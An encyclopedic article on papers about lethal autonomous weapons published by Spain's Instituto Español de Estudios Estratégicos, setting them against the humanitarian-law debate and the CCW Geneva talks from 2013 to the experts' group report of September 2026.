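# Spain's Institute for Strategic Studies on lethal autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks

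## The institute, its papers and the Geneva talks

The Instituto Español de Estudios Estratégicos (IEEE) is a research institute of Spain's Ministry of Defence, unrelated to the engineers' association with the same initials. Between 2013 and 2018 it published a few papers on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. None of the authors signed as an officer or a government official. They wrote while governments were beginning to discuss these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva, under a 1980 treaty on conventional weapons, and one author attended the first formal session.

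### A ministry institute and its outside authors

The Spanish government created the institute by decree on 30 April 1970 within the Centro Superior de Estudios de la Defensa Nacional (CESEDEN), the armed forces' higher studies centre, which was then six years old. Hidalgo García (2020) describes two later moves in *El IEEE*, a history for the institute's fiftieth anniversary. In 1996 the ministry moved it from CESEDEN to the directorate for defence policy, mainly to promote "defence culture", meaning public understanding of the armed forces and their purpose. In 2012 it returned to CESEDEN. Other offices took over much of the outreach, and the institute spent more of its time on research.

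CESEDEN answers to the military. The Ministerio de Defensa's *Real Decreto 1249/1997, de 24 de julio* (1997), in its amended form, put the centre directly under the Chief of the Defence Staff and named the institute as one of its three component bodies, along with two schools. The decree lost its force in 2015, but the Instituto Español de Estudios Estratégicos' *II Jornadas Geopolíticas del IEEE* (2026), a conference dossier from May, still places the institute within CESEDEN and describes it as the ministry's main body for analysing security, geopolitics and strategy. Brigadier General Víctor Bados Nieto directs the institute.

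The series in which an IEEE paper appeared is a better guide to its status than the institute's leadership or publisher. A general runs the institute and the ministry publishes its papers, so a reader could easily mistake one for official policy. The institute's own analysts write the Documentos de Análisis. The Documentos de Opinión are short signed papers, often by outside contributors. The *Revista del Instituto Español de Estudios Estratégicos*, which began in 2012, is an indexed scholarly journal published twice a year. According to Hidalgo García, the institute founded it because contributors wanted a recognised scientific outlet. The institute also publishes information papers, framework papers (Documentos Marco) and the older book series Cuadernos de Estrategia. Since 2016 a quarterly compilation called *bie3* has reprinted the papers from the website, so the same text can have two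 sets of page numbers.

The institute states in a standard note that the ideas in its Documentos de Opinión are the responsibility of their authors and do not necessarily reflect the thinking of the IEEE or the Ministry of Defence. The note appears on the first page of one such paper, *Temas y autorías de seguridad y defensa* (Parejo and Bueno, 2020). Hidalgo García's history of the institute carries a matching note, although its author is one of the institute's analysts. The wording dates from 2020, but it covers the whole series, and nothing suggests that earlier opinion papers had a different standing. None of the papers on autonomous weapons can therefore be taken as the institute's position, let alone Spain's.

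These papers are a small part of the institute's output. Parejo and Bueno used titles and abstracts to classify 699 of its documents on security and defence from 2011 to March 2020. The most common subjects were strategic theory and doctrine (140), the international order (132) and the economics and industry of defence (86). Military innovation, where a paper on autonomous weapons would most naturally fall, was not among the top six. There were roughly equal numbers of civilian and military authors. Parejo and Bueno note that 2018 had many articles on new technology, including the use of unmanned systems and the international responsibility that might follow from it.

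### The papers on autonomous weapons

The first paper was *Sistemas de armas autónomas, drones y derecho internacional* (2013), by Gutiérrez Espada and Cervell Hortal, two international lawyers at the University of Murcia. It treated autonomous weapons together with drones and considered a moratorium that would give states time to agree on legal rules. The institute had already published a little on drones, including a May 2011 opinion paper by Pilar Pozo Serrano, which the 2013 paper cites.

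The next author, Milton Meza Rivas, was a researcher in international law at the University of Barcelona, writing a doctoral thesis on international responsibility for the use of these weapons. His first opinion paper dates from August 2016. His second, *Los sistemas de armas autónomos* (2018), chronicles the Geneva talks up to the first formal session, in November 2017. He signed it as a member of the expert group, but he had attended on behalf of his university and did not speak for Spain. Martín Ibáñez, who holds a doctorate in information sciences from the Complutense University of Madrid, published *La autonomía en robótica y el uso de la fuerza* (2017) between these two papers. It covers a wider range of subjects than the others, from robotics and ethics to the arming of police robots.

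| Author | Series | Date | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gutiérrez Espada and Cervell Hortal | Journal, no. 2 | 2013 | International lawyers, University of Murcia |
| Meza Rivas | Documento de Opinión 85/2016 | 18 August 2016 | International law researcher, University of Barcelona |
| Martín Ibáñez | Documento de Opinión 27/2017 | 14 March 2017 | Doctorate in information sciences, Complutense University |
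| Meza Rivas | Documento de Opinión 41/2018 | 10 April 2018 | As above |

Searches for 2019 to 2026 found no further IEEE paper devoted to autonomous weapons, though there are related works. *Los Robots Autónomos y Aplicación de los Principios del Derecho Internacional Humanitario* includes in its references a 2020 framework paper on robotics in future war, listed under the name J. Aznar. A 2024 volume of Cuadernos de Estrategia has a chapter by José María Pardo de Santayana on artificial intelligence in the war in Ukraine. The Ministerio de Defensa's collective volume *La inteligencia artificial aplicada a la defensa* has sections on weapons and autonomy. Given how much the institute publishes, there may well be a relevant paper with an uninformative title.

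The Spanish military debate continued after 2018. In *Ética y control humano significativo en sistemas de armas autónomos letales*, a paper for the Academia de las Ciencias y las Artes Militares, Moliner González (2024) sought to define "meaningful human control", the requirement that people keep enough understanding, influence and responsibility when a weapon uses force. The term had no internationally accepted legal definition when Martín Ibáñez wrote, and it still has none.

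### Three rules and one munition

The legal debate rests on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, and especially on three of its rules. A hypothetical case shows how they work. A loitering munition is a small explosive aircraft that circles an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose one is circling over a town and its camera detects a pickup truck with a long metal tube on the back, parked twenty metres from a busy market.

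The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. If a tube on a truck could be a rocket launcher or a drainpipe, the attacker must first establish which it is. If it is a launcher, the attacker must then apply the rule of proportionality. In *Autonomous weapons systems, drones and international law*, the English version of the 2013 article, Gutiérrez Espada describes this rule as a prior assessment in which the attacker compares the likely damage to civilians with the expected military advantage. If the civilian harm would be excessive in relation to that advantage, the attack is unlawful, even though the truck is a legitimate target. The rule sets no fixed ratio between the two. A launcher about to fire on a hospital justifies more risk to civilians than an empty one on its way to a repair shop.

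Precaution governs how the crew carries out an attack. They must do what is feasible to check the target and spare civilians, which might mean taking another look or waiting for the truck to drive off. They must call off the attack if the facts change, for example if a family stops beside the truck. In 2017, Martín Ibáñez doubted that any robot then in operation could reliably meet any of the three requirements.

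These rules apply to each attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires an earlier review. When a state party studies, develops or acquires a new weapon, it must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but according to Meza Rivas, it told the 2017 Geneva meeting that such reviews are good practice.

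The same munition can work in different ways. Under remote control, an operator watches the camera picture, decides that a truck is a target and orders the dive. Even if the aircraft holds its height and navigates by itself, a person still selects the target and attacks it. Participants in the debate call these two steps the critical functions. Martín Ibáñez, following the defence analyst Andrew Williams, insists that autonomy is a property of individual functions within a system, not of the system as a whole. A weapon may track, prioritise or home in on targets by itself while a person keeps the decision to use force, and in her account people generally did keep it.

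A second version of the munition has no operator and follows a fixed rule to dive on any radar that transmits in a certain way. It takes no account of the market, because its rule doesn't refer to one. Israel's Harpy works roughly like this. In 2013 Gutiérrez Espada listed it among systems already in use with varying degrees of autonomy, along with the American Phalanx gun and the Samsung robots on the border between the two Koreas. He maintained, however, that nobody had yet deployed a robot with full autonomous lethal force. A third version uses software that has learned from thousands of images to recognise military vehicles, and applies this to a scene its designers never described.

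For Font Gregori (2024), in *Inteligencia artificial y armas autónomas*, those last two cases fall on opposite sides of the line between automated and autonomous weapons. Automated weapons follow rules that programmers have defined in advance, while autonomous ones rely on a model of reality that a neural network has learned. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, counted a robotic weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator (Heyns, 2013, *Informe del Relator Especial sobre las ejecuciones extrajudiciales, sumarias o arbitrarias*). By that test the radar hunter is autonomous too. Heyns noted that the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch, which agreed on little else here, both supported this wording. States have never settled on one definition, and in July 2024 the Naciones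 Unidas report *Sistemas de armas autónomos letales* (2024) was still summarising their various versions.

### How the subject reached Geneva

Human rights experts, rather than arms negotiators, first raised the issue. In August 2010 Philip Alston, Heyns's predecessor as special rapporteur, warned the UN General Assembly about technologies that could find and kill people with little human involvement, or with no direct human authorisation. He asked the Secretary-General to convene military and civilian experts, human rights authorities, philosophers and scientists to advise on legal limits. Meza Rivas begins his history of the talks with Alston's warning.

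In November 2012, within days of each other, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a complete ban, and the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its internal policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive required an appropriate level of human judgement over the use of force but, as Martín Ibáñez remarks, did not define that level. *Inteligencia artificial y armas letales autónomas* (2018) recounts how seven non-governmental organisations, including Human Rights Watch, took their campaign against "killer robots" to the British Parliament in April 2013.

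Heyns's report, dated 9 April 2013, urged each state to adopt a national moratorium on testing, producing, acquiring and using these weapons, among other activities, until there was an international framework. It also repeated Alston's request for an expert panel. Heyns argued for acting quickly because people know too little about a technology's risks to regulate it well before it exists, and once it exists, those with a stake in it can obstruct control. The Murcia lawyers wrote a few months later, with web references that run to mid-September 2013, and expected the moratorium to meet tremendous difficulties. At that point no arms-control body had taken up the question.

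In November, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed by consensus to discuss LAWS there because they considered its mandate and expertise the most suitable, while accepting that other bodies might also study the matter. The CCW is a 1980 framework treaty with mostly general and procedural provisions. Its bans and limits are in separate protocols, each covering one kind of weapon, and a state that joins must accept at least two of them. A 1995 protocol, for instance, prohibits laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. States adopted it before any army had used such weapons on a large scale.

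Talks in the CCW would naturally lead to a new protocol on autonomous weapons, but the parties work by consensus, so a single determined objector can prevent one. The advantage of the forum is that the main military powers take part. Opponents of the weapons have looked at the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which like-minded states negotiated outside the CCW. Meza Rivas doubted that this route would bring in the states that matter most. Martín Ibáñez points out another drawback of the CCW, which is that it does not cover law enforcement. Heyns had written about protecting life in both war and peace, but the discussion now excluded armed robots used by police.

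Three informal meetings of experts followed in Geneva, in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016. Governments, international organisations, campaign groups and academics took part. They could exchange views but had no power to bind anyone. At the second meeting, Heyns reported growing agreement on the idea of meaningful human control and proposed using it to decide which weapons to permit. The third ended with a recommendation to set up a formal group, open to all the parties, that would start work in 2017.

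About a hundred countries attended the CCW's Fifth Review Conference from 12 to 16 December 2016. The conference accepted the recommendation and created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which Martín Ibáñez, three months later, called slight progress. The group was to deliver a report with recommendations by the end of 2017. It had no authority to negotiate, and its mandate did not mention a legal instrument, a ban or a moratorium, although campaigners counted 19 states that already wanted a ban. The conference had planned two sessions for the first year, but the secretariat convened only one, in November 2017, for budgetary and practical reasons.

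## The case for new limits and human control

Martín Ibáñez made the fullest case of any institute author for keeping people in control of autonomous weapons. She starts from the view that autonomy belongs to functions, not whole systems. She argues that people who hand a machine the critical functions risk losing control of it, and that the law of war does not cover everything that might follow. She concludes that legal and ethical limits should apply from the design stage, and her paper ends with demands on engineers. She took much of her material from American and British specialists, some of whom had been more cautious than she was.

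### What already counts as autonomous

Martín Ibáñez holds that autonomy is always relative to a goal and to the disturbances that might interfere with it, so a system can be more or less autonomous. Some of the writers she cites would drop the word and speak only of automation, however complex the technology.

Her evidence looks contradictory unless autonomy is treated as a matter of degree. She reports that no state was yet using fully autonomous lethal robots, although 50 to 80 countries were developing or already operating battlefield robots. She also cites an Arizona State University dataset of 283 autonomous weapon systems and concludes that weapons with autonomy in the critical functions, including selecting and attacking human targets, were already in the field.

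The number of weapons in the dataset is less alarming than it seems, because it is not a count of robots that decide whom to kill. According to Popular Science's *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here*, the Arizona State researchers studied autonomy in existing weapons, such as the homing missile, which dates from the 1960s. A person points the missile at a target and launches it, and the missile then steers itself. Heather Roff, who compiled the data, told the Future of Life Institute, which funded the work, that even the word "select" in the American definition was unclear, because it might only mean "detect".

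*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), surveys air defences, active protection systems, robotic sentry guns, guided munitions and loitering weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) counted at least 30 countries, including Spain, with defences that can fire on incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft without a person approving each shot. People set the rules of engagement, decide when to switch the system on, and watch it so that they can switch it off.

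The contradiction therefore depends on the word "fully", which Martín Ibáñez never defines. An air defence system in automatic mode selects and attacks targets without further intervention, which is enough to make it autonomous by Heyns's test. Her statement that no state used fully autonomous lethal robots can only be right if full autonomy requires something more, such as working without supervision. The claim about human targets is the weakest part of her evidence, since she names no weapon that selects them. The sentry robots on the Korean border are the most likely candidates.

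Two of her other claims call for caution. She writes that the use of robotic systems has grown exponentially, but gives only one count and no earlier figure for comparison. Her doubt that any robot in service could comply with IHL comes from a study by Nils Melzer that was already four years old when she wrote.

### Delegation and control

Martín Ibáñez asks how people can keep effective control once a machine takes over a task, how likely they are to lose that control, and what would happen if they did. The main danger is an unintended engagement, in which a weapon harms people or things that its operators did not mean to attack. She takes four elements of control from *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper by Roff and Moyes for delegates in Geneva.

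The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, so that the crew of a loitering munition, for example, knows how it will behave over a town and can find out why it attacked. The crew needs accurate information about the result they want, how the weapon works and where it will operate. Someone must act in time, launching while the information about the target area is still current, and there must be a way to intervene after launch. People must also be accountable for the outcome under a known standard.

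Roff and Moyes start from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. Their own requirements are looser than they first appear, because the timely intervention may come from another system or process instead of a person, and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. Martín Ibáñez's summary leaves this out but keeps their view that where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons is a political decision.

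She takes three concerns from Horowitz and Scharre. The first is accountability, meaning that an identifiable person should answer for a wrongful attack. The second is moral responsibility, since weighing civilian deaths against military advantage is a moral judgement as well as a legal one. The third is controllability, which is partly about scale. Any weapon can fail, but one that picks its own targets could attack many wrong ones, and some armies will tolerate that risk more readily than others.

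Martín Ibáñez presents these as three matters that the laws of war do not explicitly cover, but Horowitz and Scharre, whom she cites, reported this only as the view of other writers. They described two schools of thought, one treating meaningful human control as a new legal principle and the other as a way to ensure that weapons comply with existing principles, and did not choose between them. Their think tank, the Center for a New American Security, also took no position at the April 2015 Geneva meeting on whether the concept was useful or necessary (CNAS, 2015). The concerns may still be sound, but these specialists did not endorse the legal conclusion.

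### A lawful weapon and an unanswered death

To illustrate the accountability problem, she imagines an autonomous weapon that meets every requirement of the laws of war when it works properly but leaves no human to hold responsible when it fails and attacks the wrong target.

Suppose an army thoroughly tests a loitering munition with learned recognition software, and its lawyers approve the weapon. A commander with good information about a town sets a search area well away from the market and launches the munition, reasonably believing that the software can recognise a rocket launcher. The software mistakes a trailer of irrigation pipes for one, and the munition kills the farmer towing it. The commander never chose the trailer as a target, the programmers had no reason to expect the mistake, and the testers reported the error rate honestly. Criminal law normally requires intention or recklessness,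 and nobody here showed either.

This is a gap in individual blame, and a state may still owe reparation for what its forces did. Cervell Hortal, co-author of the institute's 2013 article, distinguishes the two in her chapter of Bermejo García, Cervell Hortal and colleagues (2020), *Nuevas tecnologías en el uso de la fuerza*, and calls responsibility for the use of these weapons an open question. Ordinary weapons also cause deaths for which nobody is guilty, as when a bomb's steering fin jams. But an autonomous weapon can malfunction in choosing its target, the part of an attack for which a person is most expected to answer under the law.

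Horowitz and Scharre cite the American Patriot air defence system, which mistakenly shot down two coalition aircraft early in the 2003 Iraq war and killed the pilots. Soldiers were operating it at the time, so a human presence does not close the gap by itself.

### Whether existing law is enough

The Murcia lawyers had been less concerned with who answers for a failure than with whether a robot could apply the rules of distinction and proportionality at all. Gutiérrez Espada sets out the sceptical case mainly through Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics and artificial intelligence at Sheffield. Sharkey argued that the robots of the time lacked the sensors and vision to tell fighters from civilians, especially in wars where the two look alike, or to recognise a wounded combatant who had surrendered. He also argued that programmers could not put the principle of distinction into code, because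 the Geneva Conventions and their first protocol define "civilian" loosely and leave much to common sense.

Sharkey's objection about sensors weakens as machine vision improves, and software that learns from examples does not need a written definition of a civilian. Intentions are harder to identify. A man with a rifle beside a road may be waiting to attack a convoy or guarding his goats, and a better camera will not always show which.

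The lawyers Gutiérrez Espada and Cervell Hortal did not rule out that software might one day prevent most violations, but because the experts disagreed about this, they wanted their moratorium to cover research and development. Martín Ibáñez wants rules that shape the weapons as engineers build them, and does not ask for a pause.

Those who think existing law is sufficient have a strong reply to all three authors. The rules of IHL apply to every weapon, whatever its mechanism, so the absence of a specific treaty does not prove a gap in the law. It is already unlawful to send a machine that cannot distinguish a market from a barracks where it would have to do so, and it is unclear why a machine that can would need a special rule. An Article 36 review should stop the worst designs before they reach an army. Supervised air defences have been in service for decades without much dispute about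 their legality. Martín Ibáñez concedes part of this when she writes that some uses of autonomous weapons are illegal while others could be lawful.

Britain took this position in 2016, maintaining that new international law was unnecessary. The campaign group Article 36, which shares its name with the treaty article, objected in *Human control and autonomous weapons* (2016) that the government had given no substantive reason. In another briefing from that April, the group noted that only six states had outlined their review procedures during the Geneva discussions, and that campaigners and a few governments doubted that better national reviews were the best approach (Article 36, 2016).

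That doubt is reasonable, because each state reviews its own weapons, and a state that has not joined the protocol has no treaty duty to do so. Reviews also take place before anyone knows the circumstances of a particular attack. Reviewers can measure how often software recognises a launcher on a test range, but they cannot determine whether destroying one beside a market months later will be proportionate.

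The more basic reply is that the law depends on human judgement. In a speech carried in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ICRC president calls for new binding international constraints*, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross argues that losing human control would undermine warring parties' ability to comply with IHL, because its rules require people who plan an attack to anticipate and limit its effects. Defenders of existing law can accept this and still deny that a treaty is needed, since a commander who launches a weapon without being able to foresee its effects may already be breaking the rule of precaution. The two sides would then disagree about whether to leave that duty implicit or write it down in terms that bind everyone.

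Martín Ibáñez raises an ethical problem that existing law cannot resolve. Soldiers have sometimes chosen not to kill when the law allowed them to. A machine that followed IHL perfectly might lack this restraint and could kill more people without violating it. She also gives the opposite argument, that a machine free of anger and fear might commit fewer war crimes. She offers no figures for either effect, and they would probably be hard to obtain.

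Spanish lawyers have not settled the matter. *El Derecho Internacional Humanitario ante los desafiantes sistemas de armas autónomas*, a more recent article that cites the 2013 paper, has as its subtitle the question of whether the legal framework is sufficient.

### Ethics in the design

Martín Ibáñez wants limits at the design stage because she is concerned about what philosophers of technology call reverse adaptation. This happens when a society rearranges itself around an inflexible technology instead of waiting until the technology suits human needs, and her example is mobile phones. She fears that once an army has bought a weapon and trained around it, the army will change its rules to fit what the weapon can do. Commercial firms also lead much of the innovation in autonomy, so a rule covering only military laboratories would miss much of it.

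She reviews three remedies. The best known is the "ethical governor" of the American roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues, a component that sits between the software's decision to use lethal force and the weapon. It checks each proposed attack against constraints and blocks or changes any that would break them. It then prompts the planning software to find another course and warns the operator. The munition's governor might detect the market twenty metres from the truck, stop the dive and wait for the truck to drive off. But if it relies on the same camera and recognition software as the rest of the weapon, it will allow an attack on a trailer of pipes that the software has labelled as a launcher.

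Another proposal, for unmanned vessels under occasional human control, uses a finite-state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed list of conditions and moves between them by set rules. Its designers copied a warship's chain of command, with separate strategic, tactical and execution layers. People can inspect such a program before a mission, but it can handle only the situations its designers listed.

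The computer scientist Pedro Domingos suggested teaching robots ethics by example. A robot would learn to recognise the relevant concepts, receive a code of conduct built on them, and watch how soldiers apply it. Soldiers often break their own code, so a panel of ethicists would have to remove the bad examples. Martín Ibáñez repeats his warning that a properly varied panel might never agree.

Police use, which the Geneva talks leave out, worries Martín Ibáñez more than war. None of these remedies would suit a police force without major changes. In war, a soldier may kill an enemy combatant who poses no immediate threat. Police must use the least force the situation requires and increase it gradually where they can, so a governor programmed with the rules of war would permit far too much force. This rule also covers weapons that rarely kill, such as tear gas and rubber bullets, and companies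 were already selling unmanned platforms to deliver them. In July 2016 the Dallas police killed a gunman with explosives on a remote-controlled robot. A person made that decision, but Martín Ibáñez argues that the method of killing affects society even when the force is justified.

### Human control under scrutiny

A 2024 paper by Moliner González, a Spanish officer, thoroughly examines meaningful human control, the idea that runs through her paper. He had signed in *Aspectos éticos* (2020) as an air force general in the reserve. His paper traces the term to an April 2013 report by the group Article 36, which required adequate information for the operator, a positive human action to begin an attack, and accountability for the result.

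He finds that two of these add little, because IHL already expects attackers to inform themselves and the need for accountability arises with every weapon. The positive action is more demanding, because it can take away the speed that makes an autonomous weapon useful. He also reports the objection that IHL does not explicitly require human control, only that weapons comply with its rules. If a state evaluated a system and found that it complied, there would be no legal basis for requiring human control. Moliner González thinks the ethical case would still hold, which is a more modest position than Martín Ibáñez's.

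It is no clearer how much control would be enough. A 2014 proposal by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control required commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a way to call off the attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that combatants have lacked such awareness since the catapult, and that nobody can call back a stone after slinging it. They ask only that operators make conscious decisions with enough information to judge whether those decisions are legal, and that weapons and training make effective control possible. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, reject a single standard for all weapons. Their approach fits practice better, since defending a ship against missiles at sea has little in common with using a munition over a town.

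Moliner González would extend control over a weapon's whole life, from research to combat. As an example of why design matters, he says operators may react differently to a screen that shows a 95 per cent chance that a target is hostile than to one that shows a 5 per cent chance that it is not. His approach supports Martín Ibáñez's demand for early limits, but it worsens the accountability problem she raises, because the more people share control of a weapon, the more easily each can blame another.

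One answer, which he takes from M. L. Cummings, is to replace human control with "meaningful human certification". People make poor decisions when they have little time and imperfect information, so on this view the most important form of control is deciding beforehand which targets a weapon may attack and under what conditions. A signed certificate would also record who made that decision. But a launcher's military value depends on what it is about to do, which nobody can certify months in advance.

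The newest work has not closed the gap. *El uso de las armas autónomas*, on criminal law, describes how learning can make a weapon's behaviour unpredictable to both programmer and operator, which makes it hard to attribute a war crime to an identifiable person. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that human decisions in combat have always been opaque, distorted by fear and faulty memory, whereas an AI system can keep a detailed record of the information it used. Such a record would be valuable to the farmer's family and might expose a commander who had secretly widened the search area. But the same work distinguishes a forensic record from accountability, which requires a human being to answer for what happened. If everyone behaved reasonably, even a perfect record will not identify anyone to hold responsible.

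### Between a ban and no rules

Martín Ibáñez describes the international community as divided between supporters of a ban and those who would leave the weapons unregulated. That description omits the two-tier approach, which would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and regulate the rest. A munition whose learned software behaved in ways its crew could not foresee would be banned. The radar hunter might remain legal with limits on where and how long it flies and what it attacks, so that a navy could release it over open sea but not near a market.

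Her own paper contains most of this idea. It cites Heyns's proposal to permit only weapons that remain under meaningful human control, and the design rules she favours are a form of regulation. By reducing the debate to two camps, she makes every government that rejects a total ban seem opposed to all rules.

The two-tier approach still faces the difficulties of human control, because states would need a test for deciding which weapons to ban. If they banned only what IHL already forbids, the treaty might add little. A wider ban, for example on every autonomous weapon designed to attack people, would add a great deal, but it would be much harder to persuade governments that want to keep such weapons to accept it.

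## Whether to define the weapons before regulating them

A treaty that banned some autonomous weapons and regulated the rest would have to specify which weapons it covered. Governments had not agreed on wording for this when the GGE first met in November 2017. Meza Rivas, who attended, left thinking they should do so before trying to write law. In his April 2018 paper, he suggests that states could start thinking about a legal and ethical framework one step ahead of the technology, but he considers this perhaps a little ambitious after what he saw in Geneva. He advises the experts to spend their next sessions characterising the weapons.

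A characterisation describes the features that such weapons typically have and, unlike a definition, can leave borderline cases open. Meza Rivas's own use of the term "autonomous weapons" is unsettled. He describes these weapons as a kind of robot that does not yet exist, then writes that many states are already testing and developing systems with autonomy in some critical functions. Both statements can be true only if an autonomous weapon needs more than such autonomy, and he doesn't say what else it needs.

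By 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) was calling the weapons "already a reality". The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* defines them much as Heyns did. The disagreement with Meza Rivas may therefore be more about terminology than about the weapons themselves.

Meza Rivas is firmer on the moral question. He argues that an autonomous weapon, however sophisticated, remains a product and a tool in human hands, so people can never morally outsource to it the decision about who lives and who dies. By this argument, a commander cannot blame the munition for selecting the farmer's trailer as a target. But the argument does not settle who should answer for the farmer's death, and he concedes that these technologies leave gaps in moral responsibility.

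A government can also use this argument against regulation. If the weapon is only a tool, whoever launches it has made the decision to kill, and the government can reply that the ordinary law on weapons is enough. To justify new rules, Meza Rivas has to show that this tool differs from others in some way that matters, which brings him back to characterising it.

### What governments proposed in 2017

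The group's first chair, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, circulated questions on technology, military effects, and law and ethics, and several governments responded with working papers. Meza Rivas goes through the papers one by one. They differ on how to describe the weapons and what to do about them.

The Netherlands offered a working definition meant to help the discussion without prejudging its result, and asked for a thorough debate on meaningful human control. Belgium listed possible features of these weapons, such as total independence from people in identifying and selecting targets, and an unclear division of authority between person and machine. The United States preferred to identify characteristics rather than adopt a closed definition, and drew on the Pentagon's existing terms for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

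States disagreed more over what to do. France and Germany suggested a code of conduct to build confidence between states, and a committee of technical experts inside the CCW. Switzerland proposed a "compliance-based" approach, which means starting from what IHL requires and working out how an autonomous weapon could meet those requirements. Switzerland and the Netherlands also jointly set out how states should review new weapons under Article 36. The United States argued that autonomous functions could help armies apply the law of war better.

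Russia rejected both a political code and a treaty in advance, arguing that the existing duty to review weapons was enough. The Non-Aligned Movement, for which Venezuela submitted a paper, wanted the group to examine states' responsibility for unlawful acts committed with these weapons. It also feared an arms race that would widen the technological gap between countries.

Meza Rivas's advice was realistic because every delegation could accept it. Even Russia agreed that governments needed to talk more about a definition. The advice also suited governments that wanted no new rules, since they could discuss terminology for years without giving anything up. The session's agreed conclusions were modest: the CCW was an appropriate forum, IHL applied to all weapons, and states remained responsible for using them.

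### The definition as a trap

Jiménez-Segovia, another Spanish academic, argues against settling the definition first. Her 2019 journal article, *Los sistemas de armas autónomos en la Convención sobre Ciertas Armas Convencionales*, describes governments as caught in a closed circuit. She represented the Universidad Pablo de Olavide in Seville at the group's 2018 and 2019 meetings.

Delegations had begun by sorting weapons according to a person's place in the "loop", the machine's cycle of operation. A weapon with a person in the loop attacks only targets that an operator has selected. A weapon with a person on the loop is supervised by someone who can stop it, and a weapon with the person out of the loop acts alone. Delegations agreed that nobody had yet achieved full autonomy in the use of lethal force. Some concluded that weapons already in service raised no legal or ethical problem, while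 others wanted to discuss those weapons because they had autonomy in some functions.

Jiménez-Segovia names nine major arms producers, including the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain, that either opposed defining the weapons at the start or insisted on excluding existing ones. France reserved the term for systems with no human supervision at all. Japan wanted a working definition but said no such weapon existed. Under either view, a treaty would not have regulated any weapon then in use. She quotes a Professor Jenks, who thought that by 2016 the states had reached a dead end where they could stop, back out or go round in circles.

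She gets around this problem by asking which functions of a weapon matter and how much control people should keep over them. She borrows an illustration from Paul Scharre, who had addressed the delegates in 2014. A toaster and an anti-personnel mine are both simple automatic machines, but one ejects bread and the other explodes when somebody comes near. States banned the mine because of its task and because it cannot tell one victim from another, regardless of where it fell on a scale of autonomy. The ICRC had applied the same reasoning when it proposed to cover any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention.

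The best reply to Jiménez-Segovia, which she partly makes herself, is that lawyers can hardly settle the consequences of facts they have not identified. If each government imagines a different weapon, each will reach different conclusions. Her functional approach does not avoid this problem, because it is also a definition. It is broad enough to cover air defences that dozens of armed forces already operate. The governments that resisted it probably understood autonomy well enough to see which of their own weapons it would cover.

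States can, however, define a weapon and regulate it in the same negotiation. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers identifies the weapon by what it was designed to do and prohibits it in the same article. Meza Rivas himself soon stopped waiting for the experts. His 2019 doctoral thesis, *El desarrollo y el uso de los sistemas de armas autónomas letales*, proposes a working definition that is functional, like Jiménez-Segovia's, and centres on human control.

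### Principles without a definition

The group's next results did not depend on a definition. In August 2018 it agreed on a set of possible guiding principles, which Jiménez-Segovia summarises. Under these principles, IHL applies fully, people remain responsible for decisions to use the weapons, and states must review new ones. States should also consider the risk that terrorists might acquire or hack the weapons, and should avoid attributing human qualities to machines. The delegates copied the duty to review new weapons from Article 36 without citing it, because some CCW parties have not joined the protocol that contains the article. In 2019 the group added an eleventh principle, on the interaction between people and machines.

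So governments could agree on something before defining the weapons, although most of what they agreed restated law that already bound them. They struggled to go further. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, apparently about the August 2019 session, describes talks that ran until three in the morning and produced a minimal text. Russia and the United States had objected to naming human control as a critical issue. The group that met in 2020 and 2021 could not agree on a report, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*.

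In November 2023 the parties gave the group a more specific task. It was to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the agenda for its 2026 sessions, reproduced in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). An instrument could be anything from a treaty to a political declaration. The parties hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025, as the Russian text of a UN report (2025) records, but it needed until the 2026 review conference.

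The new chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text", a single draft that he revised as delegations commented. He introduced it at the second session of 2024. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a version from 26 November 2024 and several revisions from the following year. The draft put the description of the weapons beside the proposed obligations, so delegations could see what each choice of words would commit them to. Meza Rivas had recommended a different sequence. The description remained open for a long time, and the chair was still circulating notes on the critical functions in September 2025.

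That same month, Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the unfinished draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records the group's growth over the following year.

### The report of September 2026

The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. The report contains the characterisation that Meza Rivas had asked for eight years earlier. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, the characterisation covers a weapon combined with technological components that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention and can cause death. It excludes cases where the people who plan or carry out an attack decide on the specific target and the timing.

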